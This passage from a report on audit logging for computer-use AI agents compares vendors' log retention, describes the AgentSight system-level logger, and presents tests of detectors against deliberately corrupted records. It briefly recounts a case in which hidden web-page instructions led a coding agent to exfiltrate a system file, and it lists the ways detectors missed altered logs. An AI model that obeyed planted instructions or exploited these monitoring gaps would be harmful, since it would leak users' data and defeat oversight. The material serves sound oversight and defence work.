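| OpenAI's Responses API | Response data, plus monitoring logs that may contain prompts and replies | At least 30 days by default for response data; usually up to 30 for the logs | The developer; OpenAI, to detect misuse |
| OpenAI's Agents API | Session events, saved items and traces of each turn | Until the developer deletes the session data | The developer |
| ChatGPT agent | Chats, browsing history and screenshots | Until the user deletes them, then up to 90 days | The user; OpenAI, to run the service and keep it safe |
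| Claude Cowork and Claude Code | Prompts, replies and tool calls as text, with user IDs and times | Depends on the organisation's retention settings | Enterprise customers, through the Compliance API |
| Copilot Studio | Screenshots, action types, coordinates, times, sites and programs visited, credentials used | Seven days by default, or as long as the customer chooses | The agent's owner; others if the customer sends audit logs to Microsoft Purview |

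Copilot Studio's log is the closest of these to a combined log, but it doesn't include the supplier's own record. Its default retention period of seven days could also be too short. If the clinic discovers the express delivery charge on an invoice at the end of the month, the detailed log of the purchase may be gone. A sensible period would be at least as long as errors usually take to be noticed.

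Anthropic's list of what a Cowork or Claude Code session record contains doesn't mention screenshots. Coverage is in beta and excludes some ways of running Claude Code, including through Amazon Bedrock. It is still much better than it was for the earlier version described in Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*. That version's activity appeared in neither the audit logs nor the Compliance API, and its conversation history was only on the user's computer. An organisation has to turn on the Compliance API in advance, because Anthropic can't fill in transcripts of sessions that ran on members' machines while it was off.

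Developers who build their own harness for computer-use models from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic have to arrange most of this themselves. Google's advice to log both the requested and the executed actions is a good start, but the developer also has to decide how long to keep the log and who may read it. A hosted browser solves part of the problem. Steel provides a live view during the session and a recording afterwards, but it tells developers to keep their own log of the model's decision, the approved action and the result. Using a hosted browser also adds another company with its own data policy.

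AI companies may keep copies for their own purposes. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic requires 30 days of retention from businesses that use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to detect attacks spread over several requests. OpenAI has a system that detects such patterns while the customer keeps the data or holds the encryption keys. A customer can't rely on a copy kept for detecting misuse as an audit record, because the company may not provide it in a usable form. Even when a customer has zero retention, OpenAI keeps a screenshot for manual review if its scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material.

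### Logging from the operating system

A logger in the operating system can record programs and files that the harness doesn't track. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for Linux built with eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the core of the operating system. The logger collects one stream of the agent's traffic with the language model, read unencrypted on the agent's machine, and another of system events, such as starting a program, opening a file or connecting to a server.

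AgentSight connects the two streams in three ways:

- It tracks which program started which, so that it can trace a command back to the agent.
- It looks for system events in a short window, between 100 and 500 milliseconds, after each reply from the model.
- It looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the model's reply in the system events that follow.

A second language model then checks the combined record for suspicious behaviour. In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack. With a team of six agents, 3,153 events remained after merging, which would be a lot for a person to read. These were case studies, so they don't show how often AgentSight misses something or raises a false alarm.

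The researchers measured how much the logger slowed Claude Code on three programming tasks, running each task three times with it and three times without.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading through a code project | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a project | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average slowdown is 2.9%. With so few runs, part of each difference could be chance, but the cost does seem small.

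AgentSight would probably work less well with an agent that clicks. A coding agent's reply often names the file it is about to change, but a click has only coordinates, which don't match anything in a system event. A browser that was already open may not count as a program the agent started. A save can also take longer than 500 milliseconds to begin. The logger could still record the write to the stock spreadsheet in step 8, but a reviewer might need the action log to connect it to Ctrl+S. The supplier's database is on another machine, so a logger on the clinic's computer can't show that the order is on hold.

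### Tests with deliberately corrupted records

Several logs are useful only if someone compares them correctly. Kadu and colleagues tested whether their software detected alterations to saved records from their EnvOS experiments, in which an appointment or insurance limit changed while the agent was working. For example, they could alter the times so that this change seemed to come before the agent had opened the old page.

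In the first set, GPT-6 designed the cases from the rules and the file format, without seeing the software, and the researchers altered the records. In the second, an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview designed the cases and wrote the program that altered the records. The researchers ran that program without reading it. For comparison, they wrote short programs that checked a few basic facts in the raw logs, such as whether the limit had changed exactly once.

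| | First set | Second set | Second set without disputed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted records | 26 | 39 | 29 |
| Caught by the full EnvOS software | 24 | 25 | 25 |
| No verdict | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Accepted as clean | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Caught by simple log checks | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Valid records wrongly rejected | 0 of 10 | 3 of 16 | 0 of 7 |

The full software accepted none of the 26 corrupted records in the first set as clean, but in two cases a file was missing and the software stopped with an error instead of reporting corruption. For an auditor, an error is much better than a false "clean", but it doesn't show whether the record was corrupted.

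Kadu and colleagues dispute the expected answer in 19 of the second set's cases. Some of these objections are clearly fair. For example, one supposedly corrupted record was identical to the original. But they raised the objections after seeing the scores, so the detection rate is best given as a range, from 64% with every case included to 86% without the disputed ones.

The comparison with simple log checks also partly reflects coverage, because many of the alterations were in fields that the simple checks never read, such as the reason a run had ended. In another test, limited to properties that both methods examined, each caught 11 of 12 corrupted clinic records. On insurance records, the full software caught 10 of 12 and the simple checks caught 6.

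The records that the software missed, including some in a further test that the researchers built themselves, had several causes:

- **Copies that disagreed:** One alteration changed an appointment's status in only one of the places that recorded it. The software had both versions but didn't compare them.
- **Missing steps:** Someone could remove the end of the step list, including the approval, because the software checked only the steps that were still listed.
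- **Checks that stopped too early:** The software looked for outdated pages only up to the moment when the limit changed, so it missed some that appeared afterwards.
- **A rule that was too loose:** The software required at least one approval request when it should have required exactly one, so it accepted a duplicate.

The simple checks also ordered events by timestamp, so they missed cases where the database's own history showed that the approval came before the change. This is another reason to prefer step numbers or record versions to clock times.

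A revised version with the missing checks caught all 15 corrupted records in a later test, while the original software missed seven. But the researchers wrote the new cases after learning about the faults, so the test was fairly easy. The revised version would still accept a record if a fault had changed every copy in the same way.

The same weakness could affect the glove order. The screenshots, action log, saved DOM and tab inventory all come from the harness, so one fault there could make all four wrong or incomplete. The supplier's order record comes from a separate system, so its agreement with the harness's records is stronger evidence than their agreement with each other.

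Ordinary products can also omit entries without warning. Microsoft describes administrative logging in Copilot Studio as on by default, but Datadog Security Labs found that changes to certain agent settings did not produce the events Microsoft had documented. OpenAI's Agents API doesn't indicate whether it has cut off a command's output. A developer can reduce these risks by performing each kind of action once and checking that it appears in the log. A final entry giving the total number of steps in the session would also make a shortened log easy to spot.

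### Storage, time and private data

Storage, delay and review time depend mostly on how often the harness saves large items. Suppose the clinic's agents run 200 sessions a day, each with 60 actions, two of which are committing steps. Suppose also that a screenshot takes half a megabyte, a saved DOM takes one megabyte, saving both adds 0.3 seconds, and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each screenshot.

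| Over 30 days | Save both after every action | Save both before and after each committing step |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 540 GB | 36 GB |
| Time added to each session | 18 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Time to review every session | 1,000 hours | 67 hours |

Most businesses can afford even the larger amount of storage, and 18 seconds is about 4% of an eight-minute session. Review time is the main obstacle, because nobody at a clinic will spend 1,000 hours a month looking at screenshots. Software would have to do most of the comparison and pass only the mismatches to a person. A storage limit is still useful in case an agent gets stuck in a loop. Bernstein stores identical screenshots only once and caps screenshot storage at 64 MiB per run by default, enough for about 130 different half-megabyte images.

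The privacy risk is harder to estimate. Logging the full clipboard in step 2, for instance, would store one more copy of the alarm code. Screenshots and saved pages can also include information about patients, colleagues and customers who have never dealt with the agent. Removing passwords doesn't protect these people, because the sensitive information may be a person's name next to the name of a treatment.

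Settings intended to protect these people can be misleading. Copilot Studio's "Data without screenshots" option affects only the advanced log. Microsoft notes in its documentation that the agent's transcripts still include screenshots whatever the administrator chooses. Someone who selected this option to keep patient records out of the logs would need to deal with the transcripts separately.

Some privacy protections also remove evidence. ChatGPT agent takes no screenshots while the user controls the browser, which keeps passwords out of the record. But if the user changes a delivery address during that time, a reviewer could easily think the agent changed it. Recording when the user took control and when they gave it back would prevent this mistake without revealing what they typed.

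Restricting access involves a similar compromise. According to Microsoft's slides, only the agent's owner can open the screenshots and messages in its history. This limits how many people see patient data, but an auditor investigating the owner would have to get the record another way.

### Logging everything or mainly around committing steps

If the clinic logged the glove order only around the two committing steps, "Place order" and Ctrl+S, it would still capture four of the seven hidden points. The DOM saved just before the order would show that the agent had selected express delivery. The supplier's record would show the vinyl gloves and the hold, and the file's new modification time would confirm the save. The log would miss the alarm code, the tracker and the approval rule, which all arose earlier.

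Small text entries logged throughout the session would fill most of this gap. The clipboard entry would show the extra column. The harness could search outgoing requests for the manager's email address as they are sent and keep only the result. The tab inventory would show that the agent left the budget page after a second, and the reviewer could open that page to find the approval rule the agent had missed. This combination seems better than saving everything, because a reviewer could answer all seven questions or know where to look, and the log would hold far fewer pictures of other people's data.

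This depends on recognising the committing steps, which is difficult on pages that save automatically. A harness could keep the last 30 seconds of full data in memory and write it to disk only after a committing step, an error or an unexplained request that sends data. This would preserve the moments before an unexpected save, but not those before a problem that produced none of these signals.

The clinic could also record a random 2% of sessions in full, or 120 of the 6,000 each month, to find out what the lighter log misses. It could delete the full recordings after comparing them with the lighter log.
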